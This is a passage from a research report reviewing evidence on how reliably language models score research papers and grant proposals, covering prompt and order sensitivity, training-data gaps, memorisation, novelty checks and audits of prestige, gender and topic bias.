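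When a model chose correctly in only one order, the sound plan usually came first in that order. In these cases, Opus 4.6's explanation for its correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so those choices were not simply guesses. It still chose the flawed plan when the order was reversed. Models sometimes excused a flaw because it was common practice in the field or because the plan described it in detail. One chose a plan that leaked information into the training data because the plan disclosed the leak.

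Funders often need a score for each proposal on its own, which is harder. When the models rated each plan separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 again did best, but it rated the sound version higher in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. So a flaw that a strong model can recognise in a direct comparison often does not lower the score it gives.

Some models are much more sensitive than others to the order in which they see two texts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Order can also distort rankings of research papers. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, a paper's final rank depended partly on its identification number, which determined its place in each pair. Training the model on comparisons reduced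 the effect.

### The wording of the prompt

Small changes in the instructions can move all the scores up or down. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 ten prompts for the same 7,083 conference papers. When the prompt contained only the review form, the model's scores averaged 1.46 points above human reviewers' scores on a ten-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.20 when the prompt also included the reviewer guidelines and told the model to be selective and choose the lower rating if undecided.

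The rank correlation with the human scores hardly changed, rising from 0.38 to 0.39. Another prompt, which told the model to lower its first rating by about a point, almost eliminated the gap in averages but reduced the rank correlation to 0.32. A funder that chose this prompt because its average was close to the human average would get a worse ranking.

Prompts that mean the same thing can produce rankings of different quality. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 similar prompts on 2,780 health and life science articles. Gemma 3 27B's rank correlation with one expert's scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.28 across equivalent requests to score an article from its title and abstract. The best prompts for Gemma were almost the worst for a small ChatGPT model, and the wording made little difference to Qwen 3 32B and DeepSeek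 R1 32B. Averaging the scores from several wordings worked well for every model.

Some comparisons are less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compares a model's scores for rewritten versions of the same paper, and reports that different reviewer prompts did not change the direction or significance of any effect. A prompt that raises all scores equally would not change the differences between versions, but it could still push a proposal over a fixed pass mark.

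### Why a repeatable score can still be wrong

A funder could make a model's scores almost perfectly repeatable by setting the temperature to zero and running the model under fixed conditions. This would hide the model's uncertainty without improving its judgement.

Scores can also agree because the model gives nearly everything the same grade. In one run of the Gemma test, 2,643 of the 2,780 articles received three stars on a four-star scale. Grades assigned at random in these proportions would still match across two runs for 91% of the articles.

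The intraclass correlation would reveal this, because random grades contain no real differences between articles, but it cannot reveal a bias that repeats in every run. Qin and colleagues found that four models rated papers with long titles 0.7 to 0.9 points higher, relative to human reviewers, than otherwise similar papers with short titles. The models may have been responding to something else in those papers, or the human reviewers may have misjudged them. But if a model does reward long titles, the intraclass correlation will count the resulting differences in scores as real differences in quality.

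In Huang and Zhou's results, GPT-4o-mini was more consistent across runs than human reviewers were with one another (intraclass correlations of 0.42 and 0.33), but it agreed less with the reviewers than they did with each other. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the reviewers' average, while a single reviewer's scores reached 0.45 with the average of the others. The model had read only titles and abstracts, which explains part of the gap.

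## What can it not judge because of gaps in its training data?

A language model can use only what it learned in training and what the prompt contains. If it lacks something a specialist would know, it still produces a score, and the score doesn't show that any knowledge was missing.

### Research published after the training cutoff

A model's training text often ends long before anyone uses it to score research. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which researchers were testing well into 2026. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gives August 2024 for Gemma 3, the best model in the UKRI study. If a funder ran Gemma 3 offline in December 2026, the model would lack more than two years of research.

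A language model may rate an idea as original even though another team has published it since the model's training cutoff. It may also underrate a plan that depends on a recent method, because the training data contains little or no evidence that the method works.

The effect of training-data gaps on accuracy is hard to isolate. Konan and colleagues trained small models, based on Qwen2.5, to predict which papers machine-learning conferences had accepted. One version, trained on papers up to 2025, correctly predicted 68.1% of ICLR's 2025 decisions but only 62.6% of its 2026 decisions. Guessing would give 50%. Adding some 2026 papers to the training set raised accuracy on the 2026 decisions to 66.5%. However, ICLR had cut short its discussions between authors and reviewers in 2026, which may have made that year's decisions harder to predict.

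GPT-5.5 was no less accurate on decisions made after its training cutoff of December 2025. It got 61% of the 2025 decisions right and 65% of the 2026 ones. The 2026 decisions came soon after the cutoff, so this is weak evidence of how a model two years out of date would perform.

Scores also depend on when the work was published. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 117,650 articles from 26 fields, published at five-year intervals from 2003 to 2023. Average scores rose with publication year, and neither the authors' nationality nor abstract length explained the rise. Research may have improved, or the model may give lower scores to topics that now look dated. Thelwall and Kurt recommend adjusting scores for field and year, which would matter for a prize open to work from several decades.

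### Failed experiments and rejected proposals

The published record makes research look more successful than it is. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study in which researchers published strong results 40 percentage points more often than null results, which show no effect. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, the rough estimate is 92% minus 36%, or 56 percentage points.

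Suppose three laboratories have tried a method, failed and published nothing. A specialist may have heard about the failures at a conference, but a model's training data would include only the theory that makes the method sound promising, so the model may overrate a proposal to use it. A literature search would not uncover these failures, and even published ones can be hard to find because authors often leave negative findings out of their titles and abstracts.

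Chauhan estimates that a system which searches, summarises and evaluates could multiply the weight of positive evidence by 2.18. That figure is the product of three assumed factors (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), which nobody has measured in such a system.

There is direct evidence that models seldom predict that an effect will be absent. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 models the research puzzles from recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. The human authors proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors proposed one, no model did. The researchers suggest that one cause may be the shortage of null results in training text. They tested how models propose hypotheses, but the same shortage could also make a model less likely to flag that an applicant's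 hypothesis may be false.

A general-purpose model's training data includes many papers from successful grants but few proposals that experts rejected, because funders keep those proposals confidential. The model also cannot detect that a panel rejected nearly the same idea last year.

### Small fields, other languages and paywalls

ChatGPT 4o and 4o-mini score articles best when they are given only the title and abstract, according to *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025). Their scores therefore seem to be guesses from a summary, like those of the models that scored the Swedish fellowship applications. Such guesses are likely to be least reliable in small fields, where the training data contains little similar work.

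A model may also mistake unfamiliar work for weak work. Konan and colleagues' model, trained on ICLR papers, correctly identified 69% of the accepted ICLR papers and 67% of the rejected ones. On papers written for a wider range of AI conferences, it identified 78% of the rejected papers but only 50% of the accepted ones. Changing the pass mark reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The researchers inferred the rejections in this wider set from papers' absence from the conference proceedings, so some of the labels are wrong. Even so, the result suggests that a model trained on one funding programme's decisions may be less reliable when used for another.

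Missing text does not explain every difference between fields. In Bao and colleagues' study, scientists rated AI-written hypotheses lowest in the social sciences, even though a large sample of training text covered the vocabulary of the social science papers better than that of the biology and chemistry papers. The researchers suspect that models do worse where several theories compete. They checked only vocabulary, so models could still lack the main findings of a small subfield.

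Evidence on languages is more limited. Zhang and colleagues, who built the literature-search system OpenNovelty, warn that both its search engine and its language model may favour English-language publications, but they give no figures. Gemma 3 27B could translate the Swedish fellowship applications into English, but a model that can process a language well may have been trained on little of the research published in it.

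Paywalls probably create a similar gap. Bao and colleagues excluded papers from arXiv, a free online archive used mainly in physics, mathematics and computing, from their study because its full texts are a standard part of training data. Publishers' copyright restricts the use of many journal articles. Training data may therefore include whole papers in computing but only abstracts in fields that publish behind paywalls, and abstracts rarely explain what went wrong during the research. Nobody seems to have measured how much this changes scores.

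### What is feasible in a laboratory

Experimenters learn many things they never write down, such as how often a delicate sample survives or how long a permit really takes. A proposal that allows six months for a two-year task can seem realistic to a reader without this experience.

Bao and colleagues compared how models and scientists rated hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and the chance of being true. The scientists provided 25,139 sets of ratings of hypotheses related to their own papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, all from 2025, used the same rating scale. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any question. The OpenAI model, which searches the web, agreed most closely with the scientists.

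The scientists tended to find hypotheses more feasible when they resembled their own work, so their judgments were not neutral. Models can learn some of what they lacked from ratings. After the small model Qwen3-14B was trained on the scientists' preferences, its predictions matched those preferences more closely than reviewers agreed with one another. However, it may have learned the scientists' tastes rather than what works in a laboratory.

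### Retracted papers

Retractions are a simple test of a model's knowledge because the correct answer is public. Thelwall chose 161 retracted articles that had attracted exceptional attention online, all withdrawn at least nine months before the training cutoffs of the three models tested. He gave the models each article's title and abstract, without web access.

| Model | Retracted articles recognised |
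|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 12% |

All three models missed 125 of the articles. They rarely called a sound article flawed, making 55 false claims in about 49,000 answers about other articles. A funder can therefore learn almost nothing from a model's claim that a paper is sound, at least with these offline models.

Even when the models were right about a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. For example, Gemma 3 27B described a superconductivity paper as involving fabricated data, but the journal's notice cited problems with the materials, measurements and data processing.

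The models could not make up for this gap by reading the articles closely. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 27B to find clear errors in the full text of ordinary published articles, it reported errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal. A funder or prize committee would do better to check each important reference against a retraction database.

### When the model has seen the work before

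A model can also have too much information about a paper if its training text included the paper's reviews, citations or press coverage. It may then repeat the paper's reputation instead of judging the research. This gives a prize committee little new information and could disadvantage good work that few people noticed.

Models recall well-known papers better than obscure ones, though in one test the difference was modest. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) tested how well a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, recalled papers. The model was correct in 41.9% of cases for papers with at least 500 citations and 32.3% for papers with none.

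A model can look like a better judge than it is if it has memorized some of the decisions it is tested on. Suppose a model predicts 60% of conference decisions correctly by judging the papers, but has memorized the decisions on a fifth of the papers in the test. Its test accuracy would be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. On new proposals, which have no past decisions to memorize, its accuracy would drop to 60%.

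Konan and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.5 could recall ICLR's decisions on papers. Given only titles, the model responded that it remembered the decisions on 30% of papers from 2025 and 7% of those from 2026. But it answered "accept" for most of these papers, and after adjusting for that tendency, its answers were no better than chance.

It was also no more accurate on papers it recognised. Across several kinds of prompt, it got 58% of decisions right on the 121 ICLR papers it recognised and 65% on the 78 it didn't. For papers from other conferences, the figures were 67% and 66%.

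This is reassuring about ordinary conference papers, but less so about famous ones, because the training data may include thousands of later texts that describe them as important. The problem is therefore more likely to affect tests that use old papers' citations or awards as the right answer.

### How researchers guard against contaminated tests

The most direct protection is to test a model on outcomes that became known only after its training cutoff, as Guo did with papers still under review and Vivalt did with economics experiments. But citations and replications take years, and researchers need fresh test material for each new model.

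Unpublished work is another option. Thorne and colleagues used recent grant proposals that had never been public, so the models could not have trained on them. Researchers can also remove the answer from older work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives a research goal and two ideas, with all results removed, and predicts which idea works better.

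*AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of how well models generate research ideas, looked directly for signs that models had memorized the papers behind the test. It asked 21 models to recite the papers' background sections. In 91% of cases, the model replied that it didn't know the paper, and the models' attempts barely overlapped with the real text. Models that could reproduce more of the papers' reference lists and background did slightly worse on the main test.

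In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the researchers checked how closely the proposals matched papers published in 2026. The two models trained before 2026 matched more of the papers' ideas than the later models, whose training data might have included the papers.

The test files can also reveal the answer. Konan and colleagues examined a public set of 2022 conference papers in which the authors' names were visible on every accepted paper but on only 0.6% of the rejected ones. A model could have sorted these papers by checking for names, without reading any of the science.

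### Judging whether an idea is new

Novelty depends on what others have already done, so gaps in a model's knowledge affect its judgement of novelty more than its judgement of most other criteria. A model may recognise wording that claims originality, such as "no previous study has examined", but be unable to tell whether specialists would find the idea obvious.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions that computer science papers had pursued. Two experts and two models chose the less obvious question in 50 pairs, without knowing which one GPT-5.5 had written.

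| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Both experts preferred the real papers' questions, even though the researchers used the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, while both models preferred GPT-5.5's. The experts found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow and too closely tied to the papers it had been given. The two experts agreed on only 60% of the pairs, so their judgements are not a precise standard.

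Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. On a nine-point scale for novelty, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-written hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support this preference.

One possible remedy is to give the model related papers before it rates an idea. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this when it used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to rate the contribution, importance and soundness of AI-written research ideas. The models received no papers when they rated whether each idea offered an inspiring new perspective. An idea can do that even if earlier papers already contain its main mechanism. Liu and colleagues warn that failing to find similar work does not prove that an idea adds anything new.

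An idea can also be new because it is not worth pursuing. In Zhong and colleagues' study, experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in none of the 2026 papers. A funder that rewards ideas just because no similar work exists may therefore favour weak ones.

### How a search agent checks a claim of novelty

Wu and colleagues note that reviews based only on the submitted text can be generic because they lack the wider literature. OpenNovelty tries to supply it in five steps:

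1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the paper's main task in 5 to 15 words and picks out one to three claimed contributions.
2. It writes a search query for the task and for each contribution, plus two rewordings of each query, because different fields use different terms for the same thing.
3. A search engine looks for matches. The software keeps up to 50 papers on the main task and 10 on each contribution, and removes duplicates, the submission itself and anything published later.
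4. The model compares the full text of the submission with one earlier paper at a time. It decides whether that paper refutes the claim of novelty, does not refute it, or leaves the matter unclear.
5. To refute a claim, the model must quote matching passages from both papers. If the software cannot find the quotations in the originals, it changes the verdict to "cannot refute".

The last step protects authors from invented accusations, but it also lets some claims pass as new because the evidence against them was incomplete. Zhang and colleagues chose this because they consider making a false accusation worse than missing a valid one.

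They ran the system on more than 500 highly rated ICLR 2026 submissions. A preliminary analysis suggests that it can find closely related papers that the submitting authors overlooked. They have not yet reported how often its verdicts are correct or how much earlier work it misses, though they plan to compare it with human reviewers.

The system cannot find papers that its search engine doesn't index, which may include very recent preprints and work in languages other than English. It does not analyse figures, and converting PDFs to text often garbles formulas, so it can miss mathematical overlap. It also cannot find unpublished failed experiments or knowledge that nobody wrote down.

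### A proposal in a thinly documented field

Trattner and LaRosa describe a researcher who wants to study how well AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. The researcher has no established dataset, no agreed measure of success and no news organisation ready to take part.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody has already done this study, perhaps in a report in the local language, and that the funder scores novelty as 6 for a new study and 2 for a repeat. With no further information, a fair score is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A model without search might give a 6 because its training data contained no such study.

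Now let the model search and find nothing. How much this tells the funder depends on c, the chance that the search would have found the earlier study if it existed:

chance that the study already exists = 0.3 × (1 - c) / (0.3 × (1 - c) + 0.7)

| Situation | Chance that the study already exists | Fair novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 30% | 4.8 |
| Nothing found, well-indexed field (c = 90%) | 4% | 5.8 |
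| Nothing found, poorly indexed field (c = 30%) | 23% | 5.1 |

A system that treats an empty search the same way in every field would score this proposal 5.8 instead of 5.1. To estimate c, the funder could ask a specialist for ten relevant publications in the local language and check how many the search engine finds.

Search could also change the feasibility score. Without it, the model might give a 3 because the project has no dataset. If the model finds that another team built a similar dataset for a different small language within a year, a 4 may be justified. But if a broadcaster once refused to share its readers' data and nobody published the fact, only a local reviewer is likely to know.

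### Could thinly documented subjects stay unfunded?

If models give lower scores to subjects with few publications, those subjects may get less money and produce fewer papers, which would leave later models with little more to learn from. The evidence that models score these subjects lower is mixed, because a model can also overrate the novelty of unfamiliar work. The danger is greatest when a funder gives feasibility a lot of weight or trains a model on its own past awards.

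Human panels can have the same effect. Trattner and LaRosa compare the small-language project with one on a widely used English-language system that already has data, measures and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if panels always decide this way, the small language will remain poorly studied. The Dutch study of applicants close to a funding line did not find that the winners' later advantage was explained by research achievements the first grant made possible.

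A model is therefore not necessarily worse than a panel, and may even have read more about a small field than a panel with no specialist in it. But a funder can add a specialist to a panel, and an applicant rejected by one panel may find a better-informed one elsewhere. If many funders used the same model, the applicant would face the same gap each time. No study has yet measured whether scoring by models concentrates funding more than scoring by panels does.

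Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, judged by how much uncertainty they would resolve. Such a grant could pay for the dataset and the partnership with a news organisation before the researcher competes for full funding.

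## Does it favour well-known authors and institutions?

A language model's score for a paper may reflect the paper's reputation, learned in training, and the authors' names and universities on the first page. In most tests, models gave higher scores to papers that appeared to come from famous authors or leading universities. Nearly all of these tests used models from 2024 or early 2025.

### How an audit works

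Researchers measure this kind of bias with an audit, a method borrowed from hiring studies in which employers receive similar CVs under different names. They have the model score the same paper many times and change only the author's name, gender, university or record, so a consistent difference in scores must come from the change.

Models are easier to audit than employers. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prestige over merit* that an employer would notice the same CV arriving 50 times, whereas a model would not, because it keeps no memory between sessions.

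### Famous economists

For *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues made 27 versions of each of 330 economics papers, 8,910 in total. Ten versions of each paper carried the names of leading economists, ten carried invented names, six named a university and one was anonymous. Language models rated each version from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

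GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher under the names of top male economists than without a name. Its ratings of anonymous papers had a standard deviation of 0.58, so a famous name would lift a median paper to about the 75th percentile. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B also favoured famous authors, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. Invented names made no significant difference, so the models were responding to fame.

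All four models gave higher ratings to papers from MIT and Harvard. Gemma 3 27B also gave lower ratings to papers from universities in Cape Town, Singapore and Bangkok than to anonymous ones. In the UKRI study, this model received only two sections of each application. A funder that gave it full applications would also reveal the applicants' universities.

### Prestigious and less prestigious universities

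Howell and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. They combined 40 invented names with four universities: Harvard, Stanford and a less prestigious public university from each one's state. The model judged every combination 50 times, both as an editor and as a specialist reviewer. With five questions per trial and some anonymous versions, the test produced 402,500 responses.

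Revealing an author lowered the share of reviews that recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. This is the study's best-known result, but it is less certain than the reported standard error of 0.35 points suggests. The anonymous rejection rate, 8.2%, comes from only 500 responses and has a standard error of about 1.2 points on its own. The study calculated the smaller figure by grouping responses by author name, which put all the anonymous responses in a single group.

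The comparison between universities is more reliable because it uses about 40,000 responses for each group. Papers from the less prestigious universities scored 1.0% lower with the editor and 0.6% lower with the reviewer. On a score of 85 out of 100, either difference is less than one point.

Testing many effects at once also makes false positives more likely. If none of 20 effects is real, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test is 1 - 0.95^20 = 64%. Howell and colleagues therefore used the Holm correction on their detailed comparisons. It sorts the results by p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance alone. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

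| Effect in GPT-4o-mini's judgements | Size | Survives correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Less prestigious university, editor's score, physical sciences | -0.5% | Yes |
| Less prestigious university, editor's score, biological sciences | -1.1% | Yes |
| Less prestigious university, editor's score, social sciences | -1.7% | Yes |
| Less prestigious university, reviewer's score, biological sciences | -1.1% | No |
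| Extra penalty for women at less prestigious universities, reviewer's score | -0.6% | Yes |
| Extra penalty for women at less prestigious universities, rejections | +1.6 points | Yes |
| Black authors at prestigious universities, rejections | +1.2 points | No |

The extra penalty for women is the difference between the gender gap at less prestigious universities and the gap at prestigious ones. Women did worse than men at the less prestigious universities and better than men at the prestigious ones. Neither gap was statistically significant by itself after correction, but the difference between them was.

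The rejection rate was also 0.5 points higher overall for the less prestigious universities, but this result was barely significant at the 5% level, and Howell and colleagues don't consider it robust. They expect larger effects on weaker, unpublished work, because *PNAS* had already accepted all ten papers and few were close to rejection.

To explore where the bias comes from, they had a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, generate 8,000 academic CVs for the same names and universities. In these CVs, 31% of the women and 55% of the men had permanent posts, compared with 41% and 54% in US national data. People at the prestigious universities were also far more likely to have permanent posts, although in reality such posts are more common at less research-intensive universities. The model had evidently learned an exaggerated link between prestige and success.

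### Preferences hidden by whole-number ratings

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) audited nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of which were accepted. It attributed each paper to eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities and compared the ratings in every possible pair. The table shows the results for four of the models on accepted papers.

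| Model | Highly ranked university rated higher | Lower-ranked university rated higher | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

Llama 3.1 70B looks almost neutral because whole-number ratings hide small preferences. Suppose the model gives a paper a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7. Its most likely rating is 6, and its average rating is 6.4. If a better-known university changes the chances to 55% and 45%, the most likely rating is still 6, but the average rises to 6.45. When the researchers compared these averages for Llama 3.1 70B, the highly ranked university had the higher average in 56.8% of pairs and the lower-ranked one in 27.7%.

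These percentages count even a difference of 0.01, so they measure how consistent the preference is but not how large. The preference still matters to a funder that averages a model's scores over many runs, because averaging reveals small preferences that a single whole-number rating would hide. These could decide the order of closely matched proposals.

An author's record affected ratings more than their university did. GPT-4o mini, QwQ 32B and Mistral Small rated accepted papers higher in more than 40% of comparisons when the author had 100 publications at leading venues instead of none, and rarely rated them lower. Most models also gave higher ratings when the author was a senior researcher rather than an undergraduate.

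The preference was explicit in some reviews. One included the line "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign" (CMU is Carnegie Mellon University). Another mentioned possible "resource constraints" because the author was at the University of Lagos. In a few cases, a model instead gave a slightly higher rating to an author from a little-known university, on the assumption that this might be a first paper.

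In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) attached invented CVs to 500 abstracts and the names of famous researchers to another 1,000. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the abstracts on ten criteria, including grammar, which a CV cannot change. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, was the least affected, possibly because it contains less information about researchers and universities.

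Part of this effect may come from the choice of abstracts. To leave room for scores to change, Sajeva and Merialdo analysed the lowest-scoring abstracts when testing strong CVs and famous names, and the highest-scoring ones when testing weak CVs. Almost any change to a prompt would tend to raise the lowest scores and lower the highest. Adding a CV of average quality to the same abstracts would have shown how much the scores changed for reasons other than prestige.

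### Gender

The audits found no consistent preference for men or women. In *Justice in Judgment*, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite tended to favour men, while Mistral Small tended to favour women. In the *PNAS* audit, GPT-4o-mini's overall gender effects were 0.3% or less.

In the economics audit, three models rated papers lower under the names of top female economists than under the names of top male ones. But invented female names did not lower the ratings. The models may have been responding to how famous these particular people are, since the comparison involved only five women and five men.

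Evidence of gender bias among human reviewers is also mixed. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found no substantive effect of gender on scores, and a study of 145 journals, cited by Howell and colleagues, found no systematic disadvantage for women. However, Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite evidence that papers by women in economics spend three to six months longer in review.

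### Audits with little or no effect

Affiliations barely changed some models' scores. Alharbi gave 165 ICLR 2026 submissions to Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large with no authors listed, with authors at top universities, or with authors at invented minor universities. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively, and Pixtral's differed just as little. But both models also gave good and bad papers nearly the same scores, so these results are not evidence of careful judgement.

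*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* also found no affiliation bias in any of the models it tested, which included Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. The strength of the link between a paper's affiliation and the quartile a model placed it in was at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen 2.5 put more papers in the bottom quartile when they came from a prestigious institution.

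Models can also show the opposite preference. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Karim and Tan, 2026) had models play a professor who could share an article, dataset or CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, mainly those from poor countries. Two small models, Gemma 3n E2B and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the Global North. Need is a reasonable ground for sharing an article but not for scoring research, so these models might not show the same preferences when scoring proposals. Still, a funder shouldn't assume that an audit of a large commercial model applies to a small one it runs offline.

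Evidence on the newest models is limited to a narrower test. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename and repeated each combination 152 times. Labelling a file "from Chen" rather than "from Sergey" lowered the average score by about 0.05 points for Claude and Gemini and made no difference for GPT-6.1 Sol.

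The effects on individual documents were larger than the small averages. Gemini 4 Argon scored a book extract 0.35 points lower under Chen's name and an economics exam answer 0.24 points higher. A bias that is close to zero on average can therefore still lower an individual applicant's score. Popov tested writing quality, so the effects on scores for research could be larger or smaller.

### Are human reviewers more biased?

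Human reviewers can favour prestige too, though the evidence is mixed. The best evidence comes from randomised trials comparing single-blind review, in which reviewers know the authors' names, with double-blind review, in which they don't. In Rebecca Blank's trial at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991, double-blind review made little difference to authors at top-ranked universities but lowered acceptance rates for those at universities just below the top and at non-academic institutions. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) describes a clearer result from a 2017 study, in which reviewers who knew the authors' names favoured established researchers and top institutions.

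A 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues summarise, indicates how large human bias can be. Huber and colleagues sent 3,300 potential reviewers a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher, and varied which name appeared.

| Name shown to reviewers | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 22.6% |
| None | 48.2% |
| Little-known researcher | 65.4% |

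The laureate's name lowered the rejection rate by 25.6 percentage points, far more than the 1.7 points in the GPT-4o-mini audit. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Howell and colleagues used papers that a good journal had already accepted and invented people, while Huber and colleagues used an unpublished paper and one of the most famous names in economics. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that their results aren't directly comparable with Huber and colleagues' experiment either.

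The little-known author's name raised human reviewers' rejection rate by 17 percentage points, but invented names made no significant difference to the models in the economics audit. Those models seem to have favoured famous authors without penalising unknown ones, though weak CVs did lower scores in Sajeva and Merialdo's test. None of these studies gave the same manuscripts to both people and models, so it is unclear whether people or models are more biased.

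### Does removing the names solve the problem?

Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding, which they expect to work better than telling a model to be fair. Blinding is also easier to enforce with a model than with people, because a human reviewer can guess the author or look up the title, while a model without web access has only the text it is given. But if the model searches the literature to check novelty, it may find the applicant's earlier papers.

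A model may also recognise the author from the text. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers after the researchers had removed the names. The papers came out after the model's training cutoff, but its training data included earlier drafts and press coverage. The researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised them. Grant proposals are usually confidential, so they are less likely to be in a model's training data.

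Language models can sometimes identify who wrote a paper they have not seen before. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave Qwen2.5-72B the titles and abstracts of papers published after its training, each with five possible authors from the same field. The model ranked the true author first in 42% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11% on a similar test, but since that is below chance, chance is the fairer comparison. The model did about as well with junior authors as with senior ones.

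A model scoring proposals would have no list of five names to choose from, and the experiment didn't test whether recognising an author changes a score. But a full proposal contains many more clues than an abstract, such as the applicant's earlier results, equipment and partners. Alharbi removed the reference lists from papers to hide their authors, but doing the same to a proposal would make it harder to judge whether the plan builds on sound research.

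Blinding also hides information that many funders want. UKRI's criteria include whether the team has the right skills, which a reviewer can't judge without knowing something about the applicants. In the audits, the papers were identical, so a higher score for a better record was bias. For a proposal, the same record may be real evidence that the team can carry out the plan, though it isn't evidence of whether the idea is original.

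To keep the team's record from influencing the plan's score, a funder could score the two separately. The model would first score the plan without names, and then a person or a second run of the model would score the team using both the plan and the record. If the plan counts for 70% of the total and the team for 30%, a record that raises the team's score from 3 to 5 adds 0.6 points to the total, as the funder intended. With a single prompt for everything, the same record may also raise the scores for originality and methods by an unknown amount.

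## Does it favour certain topics, methods or opinions?

A model that never sees an applicant's name can still prefer some kinds of research to others. Viewpoint bias is a systematic preference for work that fits certain opinions, theories or methods, whatever its quality. It can enter a model's scores in four ways, for example when an interview study competes with a survey for the same grant.

| Source of the preference | Why the interview study might lose | Who can change it |
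|---|---|---|
| Majority view in the training text | Most of the text treats surveys as stronger evidence | The developer, or a funder that switches models |
| The developer's later tuning | The people who rated the model's answers preferred ones with numbers | The developer, or a funder that switches models |
| Wording of the prompt | The prompt explains "rigour" only in terms of statistics | Whoever writes the prompt |
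| The funder's own criteria | The call asks for nationally representative data | The funder |

A low score for the interview study is biased if the model marks it down for something the criteria don't mention, or if the criteria exclude work the programme exists to support. A low score for lacking national data is not in itself biased, because a funder may have good reasons to want that data.

### Viruses and questionnaires

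In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) looked for such preferences in 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals published by MDPI. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B scored each article five times from its title and abstract and five times from its full text, using the Research Excellence Framework's four-star scale.

He then split the articles at the median score and compared how often each word appeared in the titles and abstracts of the two halves. Because he tested thousands of words, he used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the statistically significant results. The table shows some of the results for GPT-OSS-120B, based on titles and abstracts.

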